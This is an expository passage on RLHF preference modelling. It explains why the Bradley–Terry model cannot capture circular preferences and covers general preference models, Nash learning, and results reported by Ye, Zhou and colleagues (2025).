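Some methods drop the assumption that a single reward explains people's choices. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), which experiments have repeatedly found. A general preference model predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer to another without assigning each answer a reward. Nash learning then treats training as a game between the language model and a rival, won by the one whose answers people prefer, and aims for a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time.

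In the example with the joke, this policy always tells the joke, because a majority prefers it to each of the other two replies. The joke also has the highest average value, though the Bradley–Terry model ranked it second. But the policy doesn't help with A and B, because A wins 60% of comparisons and so the policy always answers with A. A general preference model describes people's choices more faithfully than the Bradley–Terry model, including their mistakes.

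Such models can also be slower to train. Ye and colleagues use one to reduce the random variation in an ordinary reward model's estimates. On Anthropic's dialogue data, 77% to 81% of the resulting answers beat those from existing methods. With unlimited data, however, their method converges to the same reward as the standard one, so if the Bradley–Terry model does not describe the raters correctly, their method reaches the same wrong reward with fewer comparisons.
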